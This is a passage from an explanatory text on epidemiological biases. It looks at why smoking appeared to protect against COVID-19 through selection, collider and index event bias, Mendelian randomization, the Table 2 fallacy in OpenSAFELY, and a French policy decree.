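infected smokers' chance of entering the study ÷ infected non-smokers' chance of entering it

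For selection alone to explain the ward result, this ratio would have to be about 0.21, slightly below 0.24 because it corresponds to an odds ratio. Smokers' coughs would work against this explanation by bringing more infected smokers in for testing and raising the share of smokers among the patients. Something would have to keep infected smokers out of the study. For example, they could mistake the first symptoms for their usual cough and stay at home.

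In a separate study of 4,244 French intensive care patients with COVID-19, only 4% were smokers. This counts against another possible explanation, that infected smokers were missing from the wards because they were in intensive care, where patients were too ill for an interview.

Occupation could also explain the shortage of smokers. Health workers had easier access to tests, and if they smoke less than other people, a sample with many of them will contain few smokers. About half of the Paris outpatients were health workers. Their standardised ratio was 0.17, compared with 0.32 for the other outpatients, so occupation explains only part of the shortage. Health workers were not overrepresented on the wards, where the ratio was also 0.24.

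In a published review of the study's first version, Berlin, Le Faou and Thomas (2020) objected that the smoking rate is lower in the Paris region than in France as a whole (22.1% against 26.9% in 2017). Reducing the expected number of smokers on the wards in the same proportion raises the ratio from 0.24 to 0.29.

Using other hospital patients as the comparison group creates a different problem. In an Italian study, 4.1% of COVID-19 patients smoked, compared with 16% of patients without COVID-19. But smoking causes many of the diseases that bring people to hospital, so smokers were probably overrepresented in the comparison group, a problem Kraus described in 1954.

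### What the 40% figure means

In their parameter search, Griffith and colleagues assumed that smoking has no effect on COVID-19. They set the share of smokers at 27% in the population and 5% in the sample, to resemble the Paris study. They varied how strongly infection affected selection and allowed a modest interaction between smoking and infection. In 40% of the combinations, the odds ratio in the sample was below 0.5 or above 2.

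The 40% figure depends on which combinations the researchers chose to try, and it includes those that make smoking look harmful as well as those that make it look protective, so it is not the probability that the Paris study was biased. In the small search in the previous section, eight of the 12 combinations (67%) gave an odds ratio of 0.5 or less. Removing the column in which infected smokers and infected non-smokers were equally likely to be tested would change the share to four out of eight (50%), without any new evidence about smoking.

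To turn the search into a probability, researchers would need to judge how likely each combination was and compare how well bias and a real effect each explain the observed result. The Paris odds ratio, about 0.21, is more extreme than the search's threshold, so fewer combinations would reach it. Unlike the Paris study, the search also compares infected and uninfected people within one selected sample. The search shows that selection can produce a large false association, but not that it did so in Paris.

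### Hidden smokers and recent quitters

Hospital staff often record smoking badly, especially in an emergency. Berlin and Thomas add that some patients hide their smoking, and that others stop when they fall ill and are recorded as non-smokers. Miyara and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking patients the same questions as the national survey, but they did not check the answers with a laboratory test for nicotine exposure. When they counted every patient with unknown smoking status as a daily smoker, the ratio rose to 0.27 among inpatients and 0.43 among outpatients.

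The researchers also asked former smokers when they had stopped. Of the 105 ward patients who answered, 98 had stopped more than a year earlier and seven within the previous six months. Counting those seven as daily smokers would raise the ratio to about 0.36. Hidden smoking could explain the whole gap only if about 44 of the ward patients had concealed that they smoked daily.

Poor records can also make smoking appear to increase the risk of COVID-19 far more than it does. Berlin and Thomas cite a study of American health records in which people with a diagnosis of tobacco-use disorder had 8.2 times the odds of COVID-19. Doctors record this diagnosis for only some smokers. People who frequently see doctors have more chances to receive it and probably to be tested for COVID-19, which could account for much of the association.

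Smokers might also have met fewer people. Peña, Ilmarinen and colleagues (2022) analysed Finnish surveys in *Tobacco use and risk of COVID-19 infection in the Finnish general population* and found that 67% of daily smokers took no part in clubs, hobby groups or religious communities, compared with 45% of people who had never smoked. But Gao and colleagues cite an English survey in which smokers were less likely to follow the government's COVID-19 guidelines (odds ratio 0.70) and much more likely to say they were living life as normal (odds ratio 4.9). This makes it hard to argue that English smokers caught the virus less often because they were more careful.

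### The English cohort

Gao and colleagues studied nearly everyone aged 20 or over at 1,205 English general practices, rather than selecting people by illness or testing. They followed 7,869,534 people with a recorded smoking status from 24 January to 30 April 2020, and used national records to identify who went to hospital with COVID-19, entered intensive care or died.

The table gives hazard ratios for people who smoked fewer than ten cigarettes a day, compared with people who had never smoked. The first set adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, region and diseases that smoking does not cause. The second also adjusts for body mass index and diseases that smoking can cause.

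| Outcome | First adjustment | Further adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission with COVID-19 | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.72) | 0.64 (0.60 to 0.69) |
| Intensive care with COVID-19 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.41) |
| Death from COVID-19 | 0.88 (0.78 to 1.00) | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.89) |

The general practices had recorded smoking before anyone in the cohort caught COVID-19, so the result cannot come from patients who stopped smoking shortly before going to hospital. It also cannot come from studying only hospital patients, because the cohort included people who stayed well and hospital admission was an outcome.

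Even so, the lower ratio for deaths overstates any benefit. Smoking causes lung and heart disease, which can make COVID-19 fatal. Adjusting for these mediators leaves part of smoking's harm out of the estimate. The ratio of 0.88 is more relevant to the total effect of light smoking on COVID-19 deaths, and its interval reaches 1.00.

Smokers over 80 also had a lower death rate from all causes than people of that age who had never smoked (hazard ratio 0.89). This is probably because smokers who reach that age are unusually hardy, or because seriously ill people have quit and are counted as former smokers, rather than because smoking protects against death in general. About 60% of the cohort's COVID-19 deaths were in people over 80, so the same distortion may account for much of the apparent protection against death from COVID-19.

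One of the researchers' extra analyses supports this explanation. They repeated the comparison using people's smoking status five years earlier, which put many recent quitters back among the smokers. Smoking was then associated with a higher risk of death from COVID-19, but still with a lower risk of hospital admission and intensive care. The original association with severe COVID-19 was also stronger in younger people, so distortions among older people cannot explain all of it.

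The result for intensive care is more extreme than that for deaths, which suggests that decisions about care may have played a part. If doctors were less willing to offer intensive care to smokers, or smokers were less willing to accept it, fewer smokers would be admitted even if they were just as ill. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for both hospital and intensive care. They also calculate that an unmeasured confounder would have to be 2.5 times as common among light smokers, and also reduce the risk of hospital admission 2.5-fold, to fully explain their lower admission rate. Weaker confounding could still explain part of the difference.

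During the epidemic, smokers' death rate from all causes was 1.42 times that of people who had never smoked (interval 1.36 to 1.48). Of the 3,053 smokers who died, 367 died of COVID-19. If both hazard ratios were entirely causal, the ratio of 0.79 would mean that smoking had prevented about 100 COVID-19 deaths, while the ratio of 1.42 would mean that it had caused about 900 additional deaths overall. A model fitted to this cohort could correctly forecast fewer COVID-19 admissions among smokers, but that forecast would not justify smoking.

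England did almost no testing outside hospitals during these months, so Gao and colleagues could not study infection itself. Their results cannot distinguish between smokers catching the virus less often and smokers becoming less ill once infected.

### Nordic registers

Nordic researchers could measure infection more directly because national registers recorded positive tests. *Current tobacco use and COVID-19 diagnoses in a cohort of adult clients* (Galanti, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) studied people who had told public dental clinics in Stockholm about their tobacco use before the pandemic. *The Association Between Tobacco Use and Risk of COVID-19 Infection* (Shaaban, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) followed the same group through the second wave. *Does misclassification of former tobacco smokers explain the 'smoker's paradox'* (Shaaban, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) used answers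 to a 2014 Stockholm health survey. Peña and colleagues linked the Finnish surveys, which had invited people at random, to Finland's register.

| Study | People | Risk ratio for a positive test | Risk ratio for hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galanti and colleagues: Stockholm, February to October 2020 | 424,386 | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.75) | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.76) |
| Shaaban and colleagues: Stockholm, October 2020 to June 2021 | 418,975 | 0.78 (0.75 to 0.81) | 0.66 (0.55 to 0.80) |
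| Shaaban and colleagues: Stockholm survey, March 2020 to August 2021 | 43,400 | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) | 1.02 (0.72 to 1.44) |
| Peña and colleagues: Finland, to August 2021 | 44,199 | 1.12 (0.65 to 1.94) | Not studied |

All four studies include people who never took a test, so restricting the analysis to tested people cannot explain their results. But someone who caught the virus without taking a test still counts as uninfected. If infected smokers took fewer tests than infected non-smokers, smokers would appear to catch COVID-19 less often. Random sampling does not remove this error in measuring the outcome.

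Galanti and colleagues estimated that if smoking made no difference to infection, smokers would have had to take over 25% fewer tests than non-smokers to produce the observed result. Few people in Sweden could get a test during the first months, but from June 2020 anyone could ask for one. The association was weaker in the second wave, at 0.78 instead of 0.68, as expected if unequal testing had exaggerated it at first. But it did not disappear, and changes in the virus, vaccines and people's behaviour could also have weakened it.

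Including former smokers in the comparison group made little difference. In the Stockholm survey, smokers' risk ratio for a positive test was 0.79 compared with people who had never smoked regularly, and 0.76 when Shaaban and colleagues added former smokers to the comparison group. Former smokers had a slightly higher risk of a positive test than people who had never smoked regularly (1.07) and a higher risk of hospital admission (1.23).

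The Finnish estimate is imprecise because only 34 daily smokers had a positive test, and its interval includes both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm. The risk ratio was 0.27 (0.10 to 0.74) before vaccination began and 1.52 (0.83 to 2.79) afterwards, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. Fewer than half of the people invited answered the surveys, so even these random samples may not represent all Finns.

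These countries also offer a good test of the nicotine hypothesis because many people there use snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. It supplies plenty of nicotine without smoke. If nicotine protected against infection, snus users should have fewer positive tests, but they had more. In the second wave in Stockholm, the risk ratio was 1.14 for men and 1.08 for women, and in Finland it was 1.68. Galanti and colleagues caution that snus users often touch their mouths and can use the product indoors among other people, which could hide a benefit. The results still make protection by nicotine less likely.

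### Outbreaks on a ship and in schools

Testing people whether or not they feel ill is a better way to measure infection. Miyara and colleagues describe a French study of 661 people connected with schools in an area with many cases. Researchers tested their blood for antibodies, which can reveal an infection that caused no symptoms. Antibodies were present in 7.2% of smokers and 28.0% of non-smokers, and the odds ratio was 0.23 after adjustment for age.

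Smokers avoiding swab tests or hospitals would not easily explain this. But the people in a school outbreak are not a random sample of the population, and those who agree to give blood may differ from those who refuse. Smokers might also have had less contact with infected people, or produced fewer antibodies after an infection.

An outbreak on the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* gave a less extreme result. Among infected crew members, 45% smoked, compared with 58% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.59. The crew lived close together and had the same medical service, so differences in access to care are an unlikely explanation. However, smokers may have spent more time outdoors or shared quarters and duties with different people.

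Berlin recommends choosing people at random, testing all of them repeatedly for infection and confirming with a laboratory test whether they smoke. That would address selection bias, missed infections and unreported smoking. Smokers and non-smokers would still differ in their jobs and social lives, so researchers would also have to adjust for confounding.

### Genetic studies

Nobody can ethically assign people to smoke, but inherited genes provide a rough substitute. Some gene variants make people slightly more likely to take up smoking, and chance determines which of a parent's variants a child receives. If smoking causes COVID-19, people with more of these variants should have more COVID-19. This method is called **Mendelian randomization**. For a single variant, the calculation is a division:

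effect of smoking = variant's association with COVID-19 ÷ variant's association with smoking

Suppose a variant raises the log odds of ever smoking by 0.05 and the log odds of infection by 0.005. The estimate is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.11 for each unit increase in the log odds of smoking. Real studies combine dozens or hundreds of variants because each one has a small effect.

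The method assumes that the genetic variants predict smoking, share no cause with the disease (such as ancestry), and affect the disease only through smoking. A variant that makes people take more risks might break the last assumption by leading them both to smoke and to go to crowded parties. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy, and it would bias the estimate. Selection can also bias it, because many genetic databases consist of volunteers and include only detected infections.

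Rosoff, Yoo and Lohoff (2021), in *Smoking is significantly associated with increased risk of COVID-19*, found that a genetic tendency to smoke more over a lifetime was associated with 3.49 times the odds of hospital admission with COVID-19. The odds ratio fell to 2.42 when they left out UK Biobank volunteers, but remained clearly above 1. For infection, the odds ratio was 1.21, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.52.

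Berlin describes a study that used only UK Biobank data. An ordinary regression found no difference in infection risk between current smokers and people who had never smoked, but genetic variants linked to smoking were associated with a higher risk. Both methods linked smoking to a higher risk of hospital admission and death. Gao and colleagues note that only about 3% of the participants smoked, which makes the regression less reliable, and that the genetic results are hard to reconcile with their own findings.

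In *Cigarette smoking and SARS-CoV-2 infection*, Caspersen, Hernáez and colleagues (2026) studied 75,735 Norwegian parents, of whom 1,447 tested positive between March 2020 and May 2021. They compared ordinary regression with two genetic methods, one using the parents' own genetic scores and the other using published results from much larger groups.

| Exposure | Ordinary regression | Genetic scores in the Norwegian parents | Published genetic results |
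|---|---|---|---|
| Ever having smoked | 1.08 (0.96 to 1.20) | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.09) | 1.10 (1.06 to 1.13) |
| More cigarettes a day | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.96) | 1.04 (0.76 to 1.42) | 1.01 (0.95 to 1.09) |

In the ordinary regression, heavier smokers had fewer infections, but neither genetic method showed this. Caspersen and colleagues conclude that there is no robust evidence of a causal link in either direction, though they do not rule one out. The 1.10 in the last column suggests a small harm, but the variants gave inconsistent estimates, a sign that some may affect infection by other routes. The variants also only weakly predicted how many cigarettes men smoked.

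Unequal testing is a less obvious explanation in Norway than elsewhere, because everyone had access to tests and an earlier study of the same parents found that tobacco users took slightly more tests than non-users.

The genetic studies also differ from the hospital studies because genes influence smoking over a whole lifetime, so the estimated effects include damage that remains after someone quits. The category "ever having smoked" combines current smokers, who had fewer positive tests in Sweden, with former smokers, who had slightly more. A lifetime estimate could therefore miss a real but temporary benefit from smoking at the time of exposure. But the genetic results do not support such a benefit, and those for hospital admission suggest harm.

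### Trials of nicotine

Researchers can randomly assign people to nicotine patches, which removes confounding by occupation, health and behaviour. In *Nicotine patches in patients on mechanical ventilation for severe COVID-19* (2022), Labro and colleagues compared nicotine patches with placebo patches, and 28% of patients died in each group. Galanti and colleagues cite the trial as evidence against a protective effect of nicotine.

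The trial provides evidence only about patients already on ventilators. Nicotine might in principle prevent infection, or help early in the illness, without saving people whose lungs have already failed. The trial also provides no evidence about smoking, which delivers nicotine along with thousands of other substances and damages the lungs for years before an infection.

The prevention trial that French researchers planned in 2020 would have been more relevant to the original idea. It is unclear whether the trial ever reported a result. The Swedish studies of 2023 and the Norwegian study of 2026 do not cite one. Berlin expected recruitment for such trials to be difficult and suggested recording tobacco use in vaccine trials, which were already following large groups for infection.

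Some people now use nicotine patches for long COVID (symptoms that persist after infection). *Candidate treatments for long COVID* found no robust trials of this use, completed or under way. The only published evidence was a report on four people.

### Infection, severity and death

A smoker's risk of dying from COVID-19 depends on the chance of catching it and the chance of dying once infected. Comparing smokers with non-smokers:

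ratio of COVID-19 deaths = ratio of infections × ratio of deaths among the infected

Smoking could therefore reduce infections and still leave the number of deaths unchanged. Some evidence suggests that COVID-19 is more severe in smokers. Berlin and Thomas cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies in which patients with a history of smoking had 1.31 times the risk of severe COVID-19 and 1.26 times the risk of dying in hospital. These patients included former smokers, who tend to be older and less healthy. During the second wave in Stockholm, people who smoked more than ten cigarettes a day stayed in hospital 1.37 times as long as people who did not use tobacco.

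Studies of severity have their own selection problem, because they include only people known to be infected. The next section deals with it. Missed infections can also imitate a mixture of protection and harm, as this invented example shows:

| Smokers compared with non-smokers | Smoking prevents 22% of infections but raises the risk of death once infected by 30% | Smoking has no effect, but tests miss 22% more of smokers' infections |
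|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Deaths from COVID-19 in the population | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Deaths per positive test | 1.30 | 1.28 |

Here "22% more" means that tests detect 78 infections in smokers for every 100 in an equally infected group of non-smokers. The two situations look almost identical in the records, although smoking affects the disease in only one of them. In the first wave in Stockholm, the risk ratio for death was 1.04 (interval 0.59 to 1.84), which is consistent with both situations.

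Hospital admissions help to separate the possible explanations. English hospitals tested all their patients in spring 2020, so missed infections in the community cannot easily explain why fewer smokers were admitted with COVID-19. Smokers may have been slower to go to hospital, or doctors may have been less willing to admit them. Smokers may also have differed from non-smokers in ways the records did not capture, or they may really have had a lower risk of infection or of becoming ill enough for admission.

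Collider bias is a good explanation for smokers' apparent protection in studies that compare them with non-smokers among people who took a test. Selection may have contributed to the Paris result, but only if infected smokers were much less likely than infected non-smokers to reach the hospital. Selection alone does not explain the lower rates of hospital admission in the English cohort or of positive tests in Stockholm, because those studies did not select people for being ill or tested. The cause of the association in those two studies is unknown, and the results for snus make nicotine an unlikely candidate.

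## Risk factors that look protective among people already ill

Studies of how severe a disease becomes usually include only people who have it. This restriction can make a cause of the disease seem to protect against dying from it. Epidemiologists call this **index event bias**, after the event, such as an infection or a hospital admission, that brings people into the study. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias in genetic and Mendelian randomisation* explains that having the disease is a collider, a shared effect of several causes, so causes that are unrelated in the population become associated among patients. If one of those causes also affects survival, the others may seem to affect it too.

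### A disease with two causes

Suppose an invented disease has two independent causes, smoking and an inherited trait that 10% of people carry. The chance of falling ill is 1% with neither, 11% with smoking only, 31% with the trait only and 41% with both. Among patients, 40% of those with the trait die, compared with 10% of those without it, and smoking has no effect on survival.

| | 10,000 smokers | 10,000 non-smokers |
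|---|---|---|
| Patients without the trait | 990 | 90 |
| Patients with the trait | 410 | 310 |
| Deaths | 263 | 133 |
| Death rate among patients | 19% | 33% |
| Death rate in the whole group | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Smoking doubles deaths in the population, yet among patients, smokers die much less often than non-smokers. Non-smokers seldom get the disease unless they carry the trait, so 78% of non-smoking patients have the trait, compared with 29% of smoking patients. Smoking adds 1,000 cases, but 900 of them are in people without the trait, who usually survive.

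A short formula gives the size of the bias. Let q₁ be the share of exposed patients who have the hidden trait, q₀ the share of unexposed patients who have it, and k the number of times more likely death is with the trait. If the exposure has no effect on survival:

ratio of death rates among patients = (1 + (k − 1)q₁) / (1 + (k − 1)q₀)

In the example, k is 4 and the ratio is 0.57. If the trait only doubled the risk of death, the ratio would be 0.73. The bias can also hide real harm. If smoking raised every patient's risk of dying by half in the example, the ratio would be 0.85, and smoking would still look protective.

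As with selection for testing, the bias disappears if the effects of the two causes multiply. It also disappears if researchers compare patients with the trait only with each other, and do the same for patients without it, but they can't do this if nobody recorded the trait.

The last two rows of the table show the difference between fatality, the death rate among people with a disease, and mortality, the death rate from it in the population. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Choice of Outcome in COVID-19 Studies and Implications for Policy*, argue that people confused the two during the pandemic and that this influenced policy in France, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

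The size of the bias varies in practice. *Adjustment for index event bias in genome-wide association studies of subsequent events* found little of it in a genetic study of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, a strong genetic effect on who gets the disease seemed to create enough bias to reverse the apparent effect on survival. The paper's correction assumes that genes' direct effects on survival are unrelated to their effects on getting the disease. That assumption may fail for heart disease, where statins prevent both first and later heart attacks.

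### Patients with COVID-19 or asthma

Griffith and colleagues apply this reasoning to ACE inhibitors, the blood pressure drugs in the symptom-app data. Some studies of infected people found less severe illness among those taking the drugs. If the drugs raised the risk of infection, index event bias could produce that result even if they didn't help patients.

For smoking, the bias might work in the opposite direction. If smoking lowered the risk of infection, infected smokers would be more likely than infected nonsmokers to have another risk factor for infection. If that factor also made the illness worse, smoking would look more dangerous among patients than it is. This bias might explain part of the higher risk of severe COVID-19 among infected smokers. It does not arise if smoking has no effect on infection, though unequal testing can cause a similar bias.

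Index event bias also offers another explanation for the asthma rule:

asthma → pneumonia ← other weakness → death

If asthma makes people more likely to develop pneumonia, they can develop it without having another risk factor. Pneumonia patients without asthma are more likely to have a different risk factor, perhaps a more dangerous one. The 2015 model adjusted for many diseases, so this explanation depends on risk factors that its 46 features missed or measured badly.

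The English cohort that Gao and colleagues studied shows a similar pattern for COVID-19. Their counts work out to 208 hospital admissions and 70 deaths per 100,000 people with asthma, compared with 177 admissions and 75 deaths per 100,000 people without it. That is 34 deaths per 100 admissions for people with asthma and 42 for those without it. These figures are not adjusted for age, and they cannot show whether asthma made the infection worse or doctors just admitted people with asthma more readily.

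Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, followed 17,278,392 adults from the general population of England and also found no protection from asthma. After adjustment for age and many illnesses, the hazard ratio for death from COVID-19 was 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) for people with asthma who had not recently taken steroid tablets, and 1.13 (1.01 to 1.26) for those who had. In the Spanish studies of hospital patients, by contrast, asthma was associated with clearly lower odds of death.

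### Small babies of mothers who smoke

The best-known reversal of this kind is that low-birth-weight babies died less often if their mothers smoked than if they didn't. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* credits the finding to the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy. Smokers' babies died more often overall and among babies weighing more than about 3,000 grams.

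Yerushalmy doubted that smoking caused small babies, and thought it might only mark out women who would have had them anyway. British data count against this. *Cigarette smoking in pregnancy* (1972) found that smoking lowered birth weight by 170 grams and raised deaths late in pregnancy and soon after birth by 28%, after allowing for differences between the mothers. Women who changed their smoking habit by the end of the fourth month had the risk that went with the new habit. If smoking were only a marker, quitting should have made no difference.

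*Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* credits the epidemiologist Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues with showing how collider bias could explain the paradox:

smoking → low birth weight ← birth defect → death

*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an intuitive explanation for why a mother's smoking can look protective among small babies. If the mother of a small baby smokes, smoking is the likely reason for the baby's size. If she doesn't, there must be another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous.

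An invented example reproduces all of Yerushalmy's pattern. Suppose 2% of babies have a serious defect. The chance of low birth weight is 4% with neither smoking nor the defect, 10% with smoking alone, 44% with the defect alone and 50% with both. If the mother doesn't smoke, 30% of low-weight babies with the defect die, as do 2% of those without it. For babies of normal weight, the figures are 10% and 0.3%. Smoking raises each of these death rates by a quarter.

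| Deaths among | Babies of smokers | Babies of non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-birth-weight babies | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Babies of normal weight | 0.51% | 0.41% |
| All babies | 1.08% | 0.74% |

In this example, smoking harms every group of babies but looks protective among the small ones. This reversal occurs only if the hidden cause is very dangerous. Here, the defect makes death 15 times as likely for a small baby. If it made death only three times as likely, small babies of smokers would die about 8% more often than those of non-smokers. The argument over this explanation is therefore largely about whether such dangerous causes are common enough to produce the reversal.

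The same crossing pattern appears in many other comparisons, including those between twins and single babies, and between babies whose mothers did and did not have high blood pressure. This is one reason to favour this explanation over a real benefit from tobacco, since it would be strange if being a twin, having a mother with high blood pressure and having a mother who smokes all protected small babies.

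Other researchers think the paradox comes from counting deaths per birth. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* describes their alternative, counting deaths per fetus still at risk. Suppose 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers are pregnant at 30 weeks. Over the next week, 20 smokers give birth and two of the babies die, while five non-smokers give birth and one baby dies. The death rate per birth is 10% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, but the rate per pregnancy is 0.2% for smokers and 0.1% for non-smokers. The rate per pregnancy is more useful to a woman deciding whether to smoke. A doctor estimating the chances of a baby already born at 30 weeks needs the rate per birth, and for that estimate the mother's smoking is a favourable sign.

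It is also unclear how much low birth weight itself causes death. *Birth weight and mortality* (2006) considers the possibility that it has no effect on mortality, and that other factors both reduce weight and raise mortality. In that case, comparing babies of equal weight would remove none of smoking's real effect but could still introduce collider bias.

### Obesity and survival

Obesity raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, but some studies have found that among people with diabetes, obese patients have lower mortality. *Collider and reporting biases* lists this "obesity paradox" as another controversy that collider bias may explain. A thin person with diabetes probably developed it from some cause other than weight, and that cause may be more dangerous than obesity.

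Obesity could conceivably have a real benefit, because fat reserves might help a patient through a long illness. Severe illness can also cause weight loss, which would make obese patients appear to do better even if obesity had no benefit and there were no index event bias.

The formula can show roughly whether the bias could be large enough. Suppose a hidden cause affects 20% of people. The risk of diabetes is 4% with neither cause, 16% with obesity alone, 12% with the hidden cause alone and 24% with both. Among people with diabetes, 27% of those who are obese and 43% of the others then have the hidden cause. If it doubles the risk of death, obese patients will die at 0.89 times the rate of the others. To lower that ratio to 0.70, the hidden cause would have to make death 12 times as likely. Index event bias can easily explain a slight advantage among obese patients, but a large one would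 require either an extraordinarily dangerous hidden cause or another contributing factor, such as weight loss due to illness.

COVID-19 produced a similar pattern on a large scale. These figures come from Gao and colleagues' counts:

| Body mass index | COVID-19 admissions per 100,000 people | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 to 25 | 133 | 68 | 51 |
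| 25 to 30 | 199 | 76 | 38 |
| 30 to 35 | 262 | 90 | 34 |
| 35 to 40 | 314 | 94 | 30 |
| 40 or more | 389 | 115 | 30 |

Deaths in the population rise with weight, while deaths per admission fall. The last column is not a true fatality rate, because some people died outside hospital. The figures are not adjusted for age, and age may well explain much of the fall. Young people seldom needed hospital treatment for COVID-19 unless something else, such as severe obesity, raised their risk, so severely obese patients were probably younger than other patients. Age has the same effect here as the lethal trait, but unlike the trait it is recorded, so researchers can adjust for it.

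### The Table 2 fallacy

Adding the disease to a regression can bias the result in the same way as studying only patients. In the invented disease with two causes, smoking doubles the risk of death, but adjusting for the disease would make smoking appear to cut that risk by 43%.

This is one form of the **Table 2 fallacy**, which Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named in 2013. The first table in an epidemiology paper usually describes the people studied, and the second gives the adjusted results (Wiener 2022, *Table 2 fallacy*). The second table often lists a coefficient for every variable in the model, even those included only for adjustment. The fallacy is to read all these coefficients as causal effects of the same kind.

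DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page, points out that a regression treats the exposure just like any other predictor. The researcher chooses the other variables to suit one exposure, and they may be wrong for the rest. Suppose a model of death includes smoking and chronic lung disease:

smoking → lung disease → death

Smoking causes lung disease and may also affect the risk of death in other ways. This makes it a confounder for lung disease, so adjusting for smoking helps to estimate the effect of lung disease. But lung disease is a mediator for smoking, so the smoking coefficient leaves out the deaths that smoking causes through lung disease.

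For example, suppose smoking raises the rate of lung disease from 5% to 20%, lung disease triples the risk of death, and smoking does no other harm. Smokers then die 1.27 times as often as non-smokers. In a model with both variables, the risk ratio is 3 for lung disease and 1 for smoking. Both ratios are correct, but someone who reads the 1 as the total effect of smoking will wrongly conclude that smoking is harmless.

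### Smoking in OpenSAFELY

Williamson and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of adjustments matters. They linked general practice records to death certificates and counted 10,926 deaths involving COVID-19 between 1 February and 6 May 2020. Before any adjustment, 24 of every 100,000 current smokers died, compared with 45 of every 100,000 people who had never smoked. The hazard ratios for current smoking were:

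| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 (1.05 to 1.23) |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18) |
| Age, sex and chronic lung disease | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.06) |
| All the main model's factors, including other illnesses | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.97) |

Smokers' lower crude death rate probably reflects their younger age. Adjusting for age and sex corrects for that and shows an excess risk among smokers, which disappears after further adjustment for lung disease. But lung disease includes COPD, which smoking often causes, so this last adjustment compares smokers whose lungs are still healthy with similarly healthy non-smokers and leaves out much of the damage smoking does.

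Lung disease may be a collider here as well. The category includes cystic fibrosis and scarring of the lungs as well as COPD. A smoker in this category probably has COPD, while a non-smoker is more likely to have one of the other diseases. If those are more dangerous than COPD in someone with COVID-19, comparing smokers with non-smokers in this category will make smoking look safer than it is.

Williamson and colleagues write that the hazard ratio of 0.89 for current smoking cannot be interpreted causally, because the model adjusts for illnesses that probably mediate smoking's effects. They conclude that their results do not support a protective effect of nicotine, and that any increase in risk from current smoking is probably small.

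Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020), in *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, quote the original wording of the OpenSAFELY preprint, which reported "a slight protective effect" in current smokers. They warn that the public would interpret its table of hazard ratios as causal effects, and note that someone on Twitter already had. They also doubt that the table is much use for prediction, because a single hazard ratio from a large model does not give a person's risk.

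In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, the OpenSAFELY researchers agree that readers should avoid causal interpretations. They say they aimed to describe which characteristics were associated with dying from a new disease, not to identify causes or make predictions. That is a reasonable aim, but the hazard ratio adjusted for age and sex serves it better than the 0.89. It compares smokers with other people of the same age and sex, while the 0.89 compares them with non-smokers who had the same lung disease, heart disease, diabetes and so on. A later study on the same platform, *Factors associated with deaths due to COVID-19 versus other causes*, adjusted only for age and sex.

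High blood pressure shows why there is no simple rule for choosing between the columns. Its hazard ratio also fell, from 1.09 to 0.89 in the full model, mainly because that model adjusted for diabetes and obesity. But obesity raises blood pressure, so it is a confounder, and adjusting for it should bring the estimate closer to the effect of blood pressure. The adjusted hazard ratio still varied widely with age. It was 3.10 in people under 40 and 0.73 in those over 80, and Williamson and colleagues could not explain the lower risk in older people.

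The remedy is to plan a separate analysis for each exposure. Gao and colleagues did this, starting from a causal diagram. For former smokers, the hazard ratio for death from COVID-19 was 1.31 without adjustment for the mediators and 1.17 with it. They analysed vaping separately and adjusted for smoking, because smoking is a confounder for vaping.

### A French decree

Policymakers soon used hazard ratios like these. In May 2020, France allowed employees at high risk of severe COVID-19 to stop working and receive partial unemployment pay. A decree in August shortened the list of qualifying conditions. Diabetes and obesity now counted only if a person had both and was over 65. To justify the shorter list, the health minister cited an English study published in *Nature* on 8 July and reproduced its chart of hazard ratios. The study was probably OpenSAFELY, which appeared in *Nature* that day.

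In the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 15 octobre 2020*, a judge at France's highest administrative court suspended the new criteria until a full ruling. The judge found that the study did not explain all the government's choices, particularly the rule on diabetes and obesity. The government could shorten the list, but it could not drop conditions that were as dangerous as those it kept.

The chart was also a poor guide because people's behaviour may have affected its hazard ratios. In the full model, people with a body mass index of 40 or more had a hazard ratio of 1.92. When Williamson and colleagues counted only deaths up to 6 April, before social distancing could have affected mortality, it was 2.70. They suggest that people at higher risk may have followed the advice to stay at home more closely. If so, the 1.92 partly reflects the protection they got from staying at home, and it understates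 the danger of removing that protection.

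## How clinicians' decisions show up as predictors

Medical data depend on what doctors and nurses do, as well as how patients behave. A record contains a blood test only if someone ordered it, a drug only if someone prescribed it, and a diagnosis only if someone wrote it down. A model fitted to such records can learn the staff's judgement instead of the patient's physiology. Its predictions may be accurate, but only while staff keep making similar decisions.

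Recording errors also matter. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared data mined from hospital records with a gold standard from a study of community-acquired pneumonia. The two broadly agreed, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

### Tests that nobody ordered

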